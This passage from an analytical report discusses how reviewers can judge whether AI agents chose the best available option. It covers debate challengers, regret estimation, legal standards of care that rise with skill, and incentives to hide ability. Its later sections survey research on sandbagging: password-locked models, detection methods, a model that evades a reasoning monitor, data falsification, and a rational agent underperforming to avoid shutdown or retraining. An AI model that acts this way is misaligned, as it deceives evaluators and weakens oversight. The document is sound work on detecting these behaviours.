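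The theorem also covers only questions whose "yes" and "no" answers both have proofs that someone could check in a reasonable time. A breach has such a proof, but compliance in general doesn't. A prover without a stable argument loses even when its claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge couldn't tell such a claim from a false one. A company using their method would therefore leave many compliant actions uncertified, which is safer than certifying breaches.

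### What a failed challenge is worth

Often, a reviewer's best evidence that an agent chose well will be that a challenger looked for a better option and found none. In the 2023 version of debate, once training is over, users trust an answer as long as the challenger points out no flaw. As with claimants in court, whether that trust is justified depends on the challenger's hit rate, which is the probability that, when a better option exists, the challenger finds it and convinces the judge.

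Let *p* be the probability, before the challenge, that a better option exists, and let *s* be the hit rate. If the judge never wrongly accepts an alternative, the probability after a failed challenge is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

Suppose *p* is 0.4, so that of 1,000 actions, 400 are breaches and 600 comply.

| Hit rate | Breaches found | Breaches missed | Chance of a better option after a failed challenge |
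|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 320 | 80 | 80 in 680, or 12% |
| 30% | 120 | 280 | 280 in 880, or 32% |
| 0% | 0 | 400 | 400 in 1,000, or 40% |

A failed challenge by the stronger challenger is good evidence that the agent complied, but one by the weaker challenger is very little evidence. How likely compliance is after a failed challenge also depends on the starting probability. If a careless agent had a better option 90% of the time, there would still be a 64% chance that it had one after the stronger challenger failed.

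Judges can also be too easy to persuade. If the judge wrongly accepts an alternative for 60 of the 600 compliant actions, the stronger challenger wins 380 times, and 16% of those wins are mistakes. A company that retrained its agent after every successful challenge would sometimes train away good behaviour.

### What makes a challenger good at finding alternatives

The challenger's hit rate depends partly on its ability. A challenger that doesn't know how well log files compress is unlikely to suggest compressing them. But a challenger can make up for some lack of skill by taking longer, since it can spend an hour on a choice the agent made in a second.

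The information a challenger has matters just as much. A challenger with only the agent's log can guess that the server has a package cache, while one with a copy of the server as it was that night can measure the cache and test whether clearing it would let the job run. But the challenger shouldn't use anything the agent couldn't have found out, such as the administrator's password.

The company also has to reward the challenger for searching. If the agent complies 99 times out of 100, a challenger that always answers "nothing better" is right 99% of the time, so rewarding it for accuracy may teach it not to look. Rewarding every proposal would encourage it to make many bad ones. One remedy is to plant cases with a known better alternative, such as a server with 60 GB of worthless files, and reward the challenger for finding it. The company can also use these cases to estimate the challenger's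 hit rate, which is 80% if it finds the alternative in 40 out of 50. The challenger may do worse on real cases, because people can plant only alternatives they have thought of.

Finally, a challenger that makes the same mistakes as the agent won't catch them, and adding challengers with the same blind spot won't catch what they all miss. Suppose each challenger finds 30% of better options. If two challengers miss options independently, together they miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and when both fail, the chance that a better option exists falls from 40% to about 25%. Now suppose all the challengers come from the same family of models, and every model in it always misses the same half of the better options. However many of them the company used, the chance would never fall below 25%, which is about what two independent challengers achieve.

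### Measuring how far an agent fell short

A challenger can also show how much better the agent could have done. In reinforcement learning, an agent's regret is the difference between the best score it could have achieved in a situation and the score it got. Usually nobody knows the best score. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate regret by training a rival on the same task:

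estimated regret = rival's score − agent's score

The PAIRED method uses the estimate to build mazes for training. A program rewarded for minimizing the agent's score tends to build mazes with no way through, from which the agent learns nothing. PAIRED instead rewards the program for high estimated regret, the gap between the rival's score and the agent's. An impossible maze earns no reward because the rival fails too, so the program has to build mazes that the rival can solve and the agent can't yet. As under a comparative norm, a low score counts against the agent only where a better one was possible.

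Agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of attempts at a difficult labyrinth they had never seen. Agents trained on mazes designed only to defeat them succeeded in 10% of attempts, and agents trained on random mazes never succeeded. These results show that PAIRED's estimate of regret is useful for training, but they don't measure how close it is to the true regret.

The estimate equals the true regret if the rival plays perfectly. If it doesn't, the true regret is at least as large as the estimate, because the rival's average score can't exceed the best possible average. In the disk case, a rival that asked the administrator and waited would show that deleting the backups was at least $1,700 worse than the best option. A rival that compressed the logs would raise this minimum to $1,980. If the rival also deleted the backups, the estimate would be zero, which would show only that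 the rival did no better.

Lucky runs can make the regret estimate too high. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the rival's best run with the agent's average. Suppose a safe option always scores 20, while a gamble scores 100 one time in ten and otherwise 0. An agent that plays safe has zero regret, because gambling scores only 10 on average. But a rival that gambles ten times has a 65% chance of winning at least once, and the estimated regret would then be 80. A reviewer who wants a reliable minimum for the regret should compare averages on both sides.

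### Can language models think of unlisted options?

A challenger is only useful if it can think of options nobody has given it. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 307 moral dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half on situations an AI agent might face, for example in healthcare or business. Each dilemma offered two options. The researchers added a compromise, which keeps something important from both, and a reframed alternative, which changes the terms of the conflict. If the coding agent had to choose between deleting the backups and waiting until morning, a compromise might be to delete only the oldest backups, and a reframed alternative might be to ask whether the job really needs 50 GB.

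People wrote the added alternatives for 164 of the dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers removed unsuitable ones. Five people and 15 language models then chose among the four options in each dilemma. The table shows how often a majority of the people chose one of the added alternatives, and how often the models did on average.

| Who chose | Alternatives written by people | Alternatives written by GPT-5 |
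|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Language models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

So in most dilemmas, people preferred an option other than the original two, usually the compromise. A reviewer who compared only those two would have missed the option people preferred.

The language models chose an added alternative twice as often when GPT-5 had written it, and this was true of other companies' models as well as GPT-5. GPT-5's alternatives may have been better, or the models may share its preferences. The study can't separate these explanations because no dilemma came with both sets of alternatives. But people showed almost no such difference, which is a reason not to use similar models to propose alternatives and to judge them. The judge might keep accepting alternatives that people wouldn't consider better.

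The models' choices also depended on the instructions, which asked them to consider whether each option was ethical and feasible and helped resolve the conflict. When Choi and colleagues tried neutral instructions on 12 of the models, all 12 chose the added alternatives less often. Claude Opus 4.5's rate, for example, fell from 66% to 53%.

To assess quality, the researchers had 61 people compare, two at a time, alternatives written by people and by three of the models. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that alternatives from each source won.

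| Author | Compromise, overall | Reframed, overall | Reframed, feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2% | 53.5% | 33.8% |

The models clearly beat the human writers overall, but those writers were graduate students and graduates who had about eight minutes per dilemma and weren't experts in the situations described. The models were also asked directly for an alternative. The results therefore don't give a hit rate. Measuring one would require cases with a known better option, like the planted ones, and a count of how often the models missed it.

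The feasibility scores matter most for comparative norms, because an alternative the agent couldn't have carried out doesn't prove a breach. GPT-5's reframed alternatives were the most popular overall but hardly beat the human ones on feasibility, and Qwen's did worse. The evaluators also judged descriptions of about 25 words, and nobody tried any of the alternatives. A company can test its challenger's proposals more thoroughly, for instance by compressing the logs on a copy of the server and checking whether the nightly job starts.

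## Standards of care that rise with ability

A challenger who compresses the logs on a copy of the server shows that compression would have worked, but not that the agent knew how to do it. The agent's knowledge matters because a best-option norm sets a higher standard for more capable agents. Suppose two coding agents both ask the administrator and wait until morning, at an expected harm of $300. The first can't compress files, so asking was its best option and it complied with the norm. The second breached the norm because it could have compressed the logs at an expected harm of $20.

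If an able agent has all of a weak agent's options and some more, its least harmful option is no more harmful than the weak agent's, and often less. Best-option norms are therefore capability-relative standards, which require more of an agent that can do more. A threshold norm such as "do not delete files without permission" requires the same of both agents, as does a norm that only requires them to improve on doing nothing.

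An agent that seems less able is therefore held to an easier standard. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's calculation, for instance, the agent that deleted the backups was less to blame if it could not have compressed the logs.

### Skilled people in tort and agency law

US negligence law already expects skilled people to use their skills. Under section 12 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*, a court deciding whether someone was reasonably careful considers any skills or knowledge that person has beyond most people's. The Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted this section in *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015). Dale Cavallino was driving a semi-trailer truck along a highway in 2008 when Ronald Dakter turned left and the two vehicles collided. The judge told the jury that Cavallino had to show the care, skill and judgement of a reasonable semi-truck driver. *A Review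 of the Superior Knowledge Rule in Wisconsin* (Hackett) reports that the jury found him 65% negligent and awarded more than $1 million.

Cavallino argued that all road users owe the same care. The court disagreed. It held that people who practise a trade must use the skill normal in that trade, and anyone with more skill or knowledge must use that too. It insisted that neither rule demands more than reasonable care, because skill is only one of the circumstances a jury considers. Hackett, who writes for defence lawyers, thinks the standard does seem to rise in practice. One judge agreed with the result but thought the jury instruction had wrongly created a separate standard for truck drivers. She would apply the rule only in settings that require special skills, such as medicine, and not on public roads.

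The Hand formula can require more of a skilled person even though the test is the same for everyone. Suppose that checking the wiring of an old heater before lending it to a neighbour would reduce the expected loss by $50. An electrician could do this in a few minutes, at a cost of $15, but anyone else would have to pay an electrician $200. Only the electrician is negligent for skipping the check, because only the electrician could do it for less than $50. Skill can also affect which risks a person should notice. Section 289 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts* requires people to recognise any risk that a reasonable person with their own superior knowledge, memory or perception would recognise.

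The rule can raise what the law expects but not lower it. A comment on section 289 describes the ordinary standard as a minimum, so adults who are less attentive than most people still have to meet it. People can gain by hiding skills above the minimum, but not by seeming less able than an ordinary person. Courts would need a similar minimum for AI agents, because otherwise an agent would owe less care simply for being less able.

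Under section 299A, someone who offers services in a trade owes the skill normal in that trade unless they claim to have more or less. A repairer who tells customers he is a beginner may therefore owe them less skill than one who says nothing.

Agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, has a similar rule. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes it from section 8.08 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Agents must act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances, taking into account any special skills or knowledge they have. The Restatement applies to people and organisations, not to AI systems, but Kolt uses it as a guide to how the law might treat the companies that build and run AI agents.

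### Kolt's objection

Applied to AI, section 8.08 suggests that an agent built for a particular field should meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent working in that field. Kolt finds this reasonable at first glance but objects that it could discourage well-resourced developers, such as OpenAI and Google, from building specialised agents. Companies with fewer resources might then build them, and their agents might be less reliable and safe.

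Suppose a large developer's tax agent makes 10 serious errors in every 10,000 returns and would make 5 under a higher standard of care, while a small company's agent makes 40. The higher standard halves the errors if the large developer stays in the market and quadruples them if it leaves. On average, it reduces errors only if the chance that the large developer leaves is below one in seven, and Kolt doesn't estimate that chance.

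One reply is that the tort rule depends on actual skill. If a general-purpose agent is as good at tax as a specialised one, by the same reasoning it must use that skill, and its developer gains nothing by not specialising. But a court can apply the rule only if it can find out how good the agent is. Otherwise, the developer can avoid the higher standard by understating what the agent can do.

Capable developers may also benefit from taking more care. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They cite research on nuclear security, based partly on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that documenting good governance can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. However, a nuclear operator can't hide that it has a reactor, so this research provides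 little evidence about companies that could hide what their systems can do.

A third possible standard doesn't depend on ability. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) would require developers to build four features into their agents: confirmation before high-risk actions, clear information about uncertainty and sources, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and tamper-evident logs. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. Without knowing how good the agent was at arranging meetings, a court can find out whether it had to ask before making such a commitment. But this standard would not count it as a breach if an agent with all four features overlooked a much better option.

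### When looking weak pays

Suppose a task pays 100, a weak AI system owes care that costs 20, and an able one owes care that costs 60. For now, we treat the system and the company behind it as one party. An able system nets 100 − 60 = 40 if it reveals its ability and 100 − 20 = 80 if it passes as weak.

Now suppose there is a penalty of 200 for hiding ability, and let *q* be the probability of detection. Hiding then nets 80 − 200*q* on average, so candour pays only if

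40 ≥ 80 − 200*q*

which means that *q* must be at least 0.2, or 20%. In general, the detection probability has to be at least the cost of the care avoided divided by the penalty.

That may be hard to achieve through the courts, which usually investigate only after something has gone wrong. If one task in 100 leads to an accident, and half of all investigations uncover the hidden ability, *q* is only 0.5%. The penalty would then have to be 8,000, or 80 times what the task pays. Tests could raise *q* without waiting for accidents, as long as the systems don't hide their abilities in the tests too.

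Customers can make candour more attractive by paying more for a system they know to be able.

| Extra pay for known ability | Candid system nets | Hidden system nets, if undetected | Detection needed for candour to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 | 20% |
| 20 | 60 | 80 | 10% |
| 40 | 80 | 80 | 0% |

### Why silence doesn't reveal ability

In some markets, hiding information doesn't work even if nobody penalizes it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that sellers who can prove their quality at no cost will do so, because buyers expect the worst of those who stay silent. Suppose four AI systems are worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to a buyer. If no developer proved anything, the buyer would pay the average, 70, for any system. The developers of the two best systems can get more by proving their worth. The buyer will then pay only 50 for either of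 the others, so the developer of the system worth 60 also offers proof. Through this process, which economists call unravelling, the buyer learns that the one remaining system is worth 40.

Unravelling works here because buyers reward ability. Under a capability-relative standard, developers of weak systems are the ones with a reason to offer proof, because they want to owe care costing 20 instead of 60. If they could prove weakness, a reviewer could safely assume that any system without such proof was able. But inability generally can't be proved. A system can prove that it is able to compress files by compressing some, while a failed attempt could mean either that it can't or that it is failing on purpose. Weak systems therefore can't be distinguished from able ones that offer no proof. A reviewer who assumed that every system without proof was able would demand care that the weak ones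 might be unable to provide.

Holding missing evidence against a party makes more sense when that party could easily have supplied it. Yao suggests that if logs are missing or selective, a court could draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled the logging. A company can keep a complete log regardless of how capable its agent is.

Regulators can also use measures of ability that don't depend on how a system performs. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. A model can't reduce that number by doing badly on a test. But its developer could stay under the threshold by training it with slightly less computation, and two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in ability.

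Showing its full ability hurts an agent even more when today's performance sets tomorrow's standard. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and their classic example is the Soviet factory whose planners raised its target after a good year. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of $1 for each unit above a target of 100, each extra unit takes effort he values at $0.80, and next year's target will be whatever the factory makes this year. If it makes 120 units, he gains $4 this year but then has to put in $16 worth of extra effort every year just to meet the new target, so he does better by making only 100.

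Similarly, once an AI agent has compressed one server's logs, a reviewer may expect it to do so every time. In the earlier example, if a system that showed its ability once were held to the higher standard of care on ten tasks, it would lose 400 by being candid. A single penalty of 200 after the tenth task would not be enough to deter it from hiding its ability, even if it were certain to be caught.

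### Two antitrust cases against carmakers

If the law compares each company with the rest of its industry, companies can also keep the standard low by agreeing that none of them will do better. Courts can partly guard against this because they don't have to accept common practice as reasonable. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by operating without a working radio, even though it was common for tugs not to have one. But a court has to know that a better precaution is possible, and it often learns this from a competitor that has adopted one.

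In 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the department accused them of "hindering and delaying" the development of antipollution devices since as early as 1953. The federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on these devices. According to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the government alleged an agreement to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them. Such an agreement would have violated section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels.

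The two sides settled after eight months of negotiation, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The final judgment, dated 29 October 1969 in the US Department of Justice's *Modified Final Judgment*, imposed no fine. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), it prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information about their emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards. If every manufacturer tells a regulator the same thing about what is technically possible, the regulator may be unable to learn that one of them could do better.

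The European case ended in July 2021, when the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had colluded over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. The companies acknowledged the wrongdoing. A letter in the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) dates the conduct from 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014. The collusion concerned selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust using a urea solution called AdBlue.

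The companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel on one tank, according to EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021). These choices limit how much AdBlue a car can use. If a 16-litre tank has to last 16,000 km, for example, the car can use only one litre per 1,000 km, even if more would make the exhaust cleaner. According to Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel*, the companies agreed not to use the technology's full potential to clean beyond the legal minimum. The Commission dropped a separate allegation about particle filters for lack of evidence.

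The European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group a total of €875,189,000. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. It would otherwise have owed about €727 million, according to Competition Intelligence's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning* (2021). The decision was the Commission's first against a cartel based solely on restricting technical development, according to DieselNet's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for colluding on urea-SCR technology* (2021).

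The EU emission limits were threshold norms, and the companies' offence was agreeing not to compete to do better than the limits required. The case shows that companies will hold back an ability when using it would put pressure on all of them, but not that they did so to get an easier standard of care. Daimler's immunity shows how a regulator can reward candour and make detection more likely, since any cartel member can report the others. A developer that hides its own model's ability has no partner to report it, though its employees could.

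### Developers, deployers and trained systems

In practice, the developer of an AI system, the deployer that puts it to work, and the system itself have different incentives, although the incentive model has so far treated the system and the company behind it as one party.

Developers want customers to think their systems are capable, even if they would rather a court thought otherwise. A developer that has advertised its agent as an expert accountant will find it hard to convince a court that the agent knew little about tax. Fines can also influence developers, since developers pay them.

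A deployer may know less than the developer about what an agent can do, and it has a reason not to find out, because it may have to pay for the extra care, for instance by having staff review more of the agent's work. Kolt quotes a related warning from Matthew Oliver that if liability depends on how much control the operator has over an agent, operators could avoid it by failing to control their agents. Kolt would instead assign liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. He also points to the rule in agency law that people are liable for negligence in selecting or supervising their agents. Under a similar rule for AI, a deployer that chose a weak agent to owe less care could be liable for that choice.

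Fines don't give a trained system the same incentive, because it doesn't necessarily care about money. Kolt adds that the harm AI agents cause often comes from a lack of competence rather than motivation. Fines might work on systems built to care about their own finances, but those systems would also have a reason to put their own interests ahead of their users'.

A system can still learn to hide its abilities even if money doesn't influence it. Suppose a developer uses a capability-relative standard to score a system during training, and the system scores 40 when it shows its full ability and 80 when it seems weak. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring behaviour more common, so if the system sometimes underperforms by chance and is judged by the easier standard, it will learn to underperform more often, even if the developer wanted it to be candid. The developer could prevent this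 by detecting more than 20% of such cases during training and deducting 200 points for each one detected. A court fine two years later may change how the developer trains its next system, but it would come too late to affect what this one learned.

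## Experiments on AI systems that understate their abilities

If AI systems can learn to look weak, a reviewer needs some way to find out what a system could have done. Researchers have worked on a closely related problem, which is that a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform to look less able than it is, when developers test whether it can do dangerous things. The test results help developers decide how to restrict a new model, so if the model sandbagged, they might release it with too few safeguards.

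### Reasons for a poor result

Suppose a company tests whether its coding agent can compress log files, and the agent doesn't do it. There are at least four possible reasons, and they imply different things about which options the agent had.

| Why the agent didn't compress the files | Was compression an option? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't know how | No |
| It refused to try | Yes, though it may have been right to refuse |
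| The prompt didn't bring out an ability it has | Depends on what the reviewer means by "could have" |
| It was sandbagging | Yes |

Refusals are usually easy to see, but they can distort a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September 2026, reports results on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Astra scored 63.33%, below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90.00%. The higher figure is an upper limit, since Astra might have got some of the refused questions wrong, but the lower one is weak evidence that Astra knows less than the experts.

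A model can also state that it will sandbag and then not do it. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompts designed to make models more aware of being evaluated. On programming tasks, models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform, and then produced correct code.

### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run mainly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, difficult science questions, tic-tac-toe and computer security challenges.

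The red team trained two of the models to underperform unless their input contained a particular trigger, called a password. With the password, each model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test. The password gave no help with the questions, so the improvement proved that the model already had the ability, but only the red team had this proof.

The other three models were benign, meaning they weren't sandbagging, though the red team trained two of them to have odd habits that would mislead the blue team. The rules didn't allow this training to lower a benign model's scores by more than five points. Taylor and colleagues say they needed this rule because nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has really lost an ability.

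The blue team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a benign model.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
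| Oak | Sandbagging only on security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It was right only about Oak, and even then it was most suspicious of Oak's results on the reasoning puzzles, where Oak wasn't sandbagging. It concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". (The blue team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because it needed extreme ones to win.)

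The team spent much of its effort reading transcripts of the tests, partly with AI agents that looked for implausible mistakes. Nothing in Cedar's transcripts looked suspicious, because Cedar made the same kinds of mistake as a genuinely weaker model. But one of the agents found Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions suspicious because it was so close to half. Yew's padding made the team overestimate what the model could do, so its honest failures looked deliberate. A reviewer who overestimates an AI agent could similarly blame it for not taking options it never had.

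The blue team also tried different prompts, hoping that a sandbagger would improve more than a benign model. But Cedar improved less than Yew, and even irrelevant text could raise a benign model's score. A more promising method was a probe, a simple classifier meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probe gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but it also reacted to the double negatives that Baobab and Oak used, so the team didn't rely on it.

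After the game, the researchers added random noise to the sandbaggers' weights, which can disrupt whatever is holding a model back. On average, the best noisy version scored 9.4% more than the original where the models were sandbagging and 3.8% more where they were performing well. The difference was too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger.

### What training shows about an agent's options

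In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and was allowed to train the models. For each test, it trained the suspect model repeatedly on one example of a stronger model answering a question correctly. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team correctly changed its verdict on that model. The team also cleared Maple, but it ran out of time to train Yew at all or to train Oak on the security challenges. Its final verdicts were correct for two of the five models.

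Later analysis showed that training on a single example recovered the full performance of both sandbaggers. But the same training also raised some benign models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and a small model that the team knew to be benign gained 10 on some of the reasoning puzzles. In tic-tac-toe, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the moves in the example.

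These false positives are a serious problem for a reviewer applying a comparative norm, because an ability that appears only after training may not have been an option when the model acted. The tic-tac-toe example supplied the moves, so the training probably taught the models something new. The science questions are less clear, because one worked answer can't teach a model much physics or chemistry. Baobab probably already had relevant knowledge but used it badly. On a strict reading of "could have", the better answers still weren't options for Baobab before the training.

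The two effects can also occur in the same model. The password raised Oak's score on the security challenges by 13 points, while training would have raised it by about 35. A reviewer who had only the trained score might conclude that Oak had been hiding 35 points of ability, although the password accounts for only 13 of them. Oak may have learned to solve some of the remaining challenges from the example, and a better prompt might have been enough for others.

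The blue team's procedure could also exaggerate any model's gain, because the team saved several versions during training and kept the one with the highest test score, which may have been partly due to luck.

Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to remove sandbagging, whether or not the developer can detect the sandbagging. If the training also improves a benign model, that matters little to a developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could become. But a reviewer who wants to know whether an agent could have compressed the logs last night would learn more by rerunning a saved copy of the agent without further training.

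The example also has to match the hidden ability. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the security challenges by 17 points, because Cedar was sandbagging almost everywhere, but training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its security score. Training can therefore help show that an alternative was available, but a reviewer may have to think of that alternative first. To find out whether an agent was hiding an ability to compress logs, for instance, the reviewer might need an example of log compression.

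The game involved one blue team and only ten models, five of them in an easier practice round, so it can't show how often any method works. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with a password may be easier to restore than one that has its own reasons for underperforming. A model with its own reasons might do well during training and still underperform elsewhere. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct example to train it on.

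### Tests that use only the scores

Outside reviewers often can't train a model or look inside it, so researchers have tried to detect sandbagging from scores alone. One method comes from psychologists who assess patients suspected of faking memory loss or other symptoms. Someone who guesses on all of 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 10 or fewer right is about one in 7,000, so anyone who scores that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

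This method didn't work on small language models. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that when told to underperform, they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks the third option also gets about 25 right if the correct answers are evenly spread, as it would by guessing. Shuffling the options can reveal this habit, which *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes in Llama-3-8B. But a more sophisticated model could in principle avoid this pattern too.

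Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, instead calculate what a perfectly rational sandbagger would do and look for that behaviour. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. In this version, the agent first takes *T* tests. It wants high scores, but a higher score means a more dangerous response. If its total reaches a limit *h*\*, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it, and it loses what it has earned and any later reward. Otherwise, it can act freely for another *T*′ rounds.

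Let *μ* be the average reward from the agent's most dangerous action, and let *P* be its chance of staying below the limit. Its expected total reward is

(expected reward during the tests) + *P* × *T*′ × *μ*

In the simulations, *T* is 50 and *μ* is 78.4. If *T*′ is 100, the rounds after release are worth 7,840 in total. Raising the chance of release by one percentage point is then worth 78.4, as much as the most dangerous action earns in a round. A rational agent therefore underperforms whenever full effort would put release at much risk. With a limit of 200, which about three rounds of full effort would exceed, the agent soon settles mainly on an action that averages 2.4. With a limit of 1,000, it makes a full effort for about five to ten rounds before holding back.

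Dyer and colleagues' test compares the probability that a rational sandbagger would produce the observed scores with the probability that an incompetent agent would. For example, the most dangerous action has a 75% chance of scoring 90, while the weakest has a 1% chance. A score of 90 in a round where a sandbagger would make a full effort therefore favours sandbagging over incompetence by 75 to 1.

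With a limit of 500, the test separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly, even when the sandbagger expected 10²⁰⁰ rounds of freedom. A limit of 100 allows a sandbagger only one extremely dangerous answer, so it has to behave almost exactly like an incompetent agent from the start. This made the test almost useless, even when the sandbagger expected only about 100 rounds of freedom. Dyer and colleagues suggest that evaluators could make sandbagging easier to detect by not letting the agent know how strict the limit is.

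These were simulations in which the researchers knew how likely each action was to produce each score. The simulated incompetent agent had almost no dangerous ability and always took the weakest action. An agent with moderate ability might be much harder to tell from a sandbagger. Dyer and colleagues add that an agent aware of the test could sandbag in a way the test isn't designed to detect.

### Reports on models from 2026

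OpenAI told Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform, and tested whether it could detect this sandbagging. On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Another AI system read the reasoning the models wrote before answering and looked for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol on nearly 100% of the questions it sandbagged, but caught Astra on fewer than 11%. On a programming test, the monitor never caught Astra.

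The first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice caught almost none of the WMDP cases from either model, even when OpenAI hadn't told the models to avoid detection. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

This experiment shows only that Astra can sandbag covertly when told to. When OpenAI only mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, Astra didn't become harder to catch on WMDP. In separate tests reported in the system card, the UK AI Security Institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

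Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. Falsifying data is deliberately bad work, but not necessarily an attempt to look less able. Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rate as substantial evidence that the model is well behaved, partly because Astra often wrote that it was being evaluated (in 41.1% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at a higher one).

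Anthropic looks for sandbagging in the transcripts of its tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the company's account of using an AI model to review a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. The web page *Sandbagging* describes a similar review for Claude Mythos Preview, covering 403 transcripts from the final model and 597 from a version that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Anthropic used that version for biology, where refusals would otherwise lower the scores. This helps to separate refusal from inability.

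If a review of 1,000 random transcripts finds nothing, probably fewer than about 0.3% contain signs the grader would recognise. The review can't rule out sandbagging that leaves no such signs, like Cedar's. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks a model that sandbagged would probably mention it at some point in its reasoning. Astra's results are a reason to doubt this for models that are good at controlling what they write.

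### Avoiding retraining and avoiding a duty

None of these experiments shows an AI system understating its abilities in order to escape a duty. The red team trained Cedar and Oak to underperform, and OpenAI told Astra to underperform. Dyer and colleagues' agent underperforms to avoid being shut down or retrained.

The experiment in *Propensities Please* (2026) gives a model a reason to sandbag but again uses the threat of retraining. The researchers tell the model that its goal is to help as many users as possible and that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would get in the way. Before one question, they add a note saying that the model has already answered 10 correctly and that models with more than 10 correct answers will have some of their abilities removed. They then compare the model's answers with and without the note. A model that does worse with the note is probably trying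 to keep its abilities, not to avoid a stricter standard.

The closest thing to evidence about duties is a suspicion reported by Transformer, a publication that covers AI. It quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as being "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks "it doesn't like". That would be a way of avoiding work, but even if he is right, a model might do a disliked task badly without expecting a poor result to lower the standard it has to meet.

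Researchers could test for this by changing the note. One group of models would read that any model with more than 10 correct answers must compare three alternatives before every later action. The other group would read that every model must do so, whatever its score. Both groups would face the same extra work, but only the first could avoid it by giving wrong answers. If the first group did worse on questions that both could normally answer, that would be evidence that its models were sandbagging to escape the duty.

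## Lists of alternatives in an agent's stated reasoning

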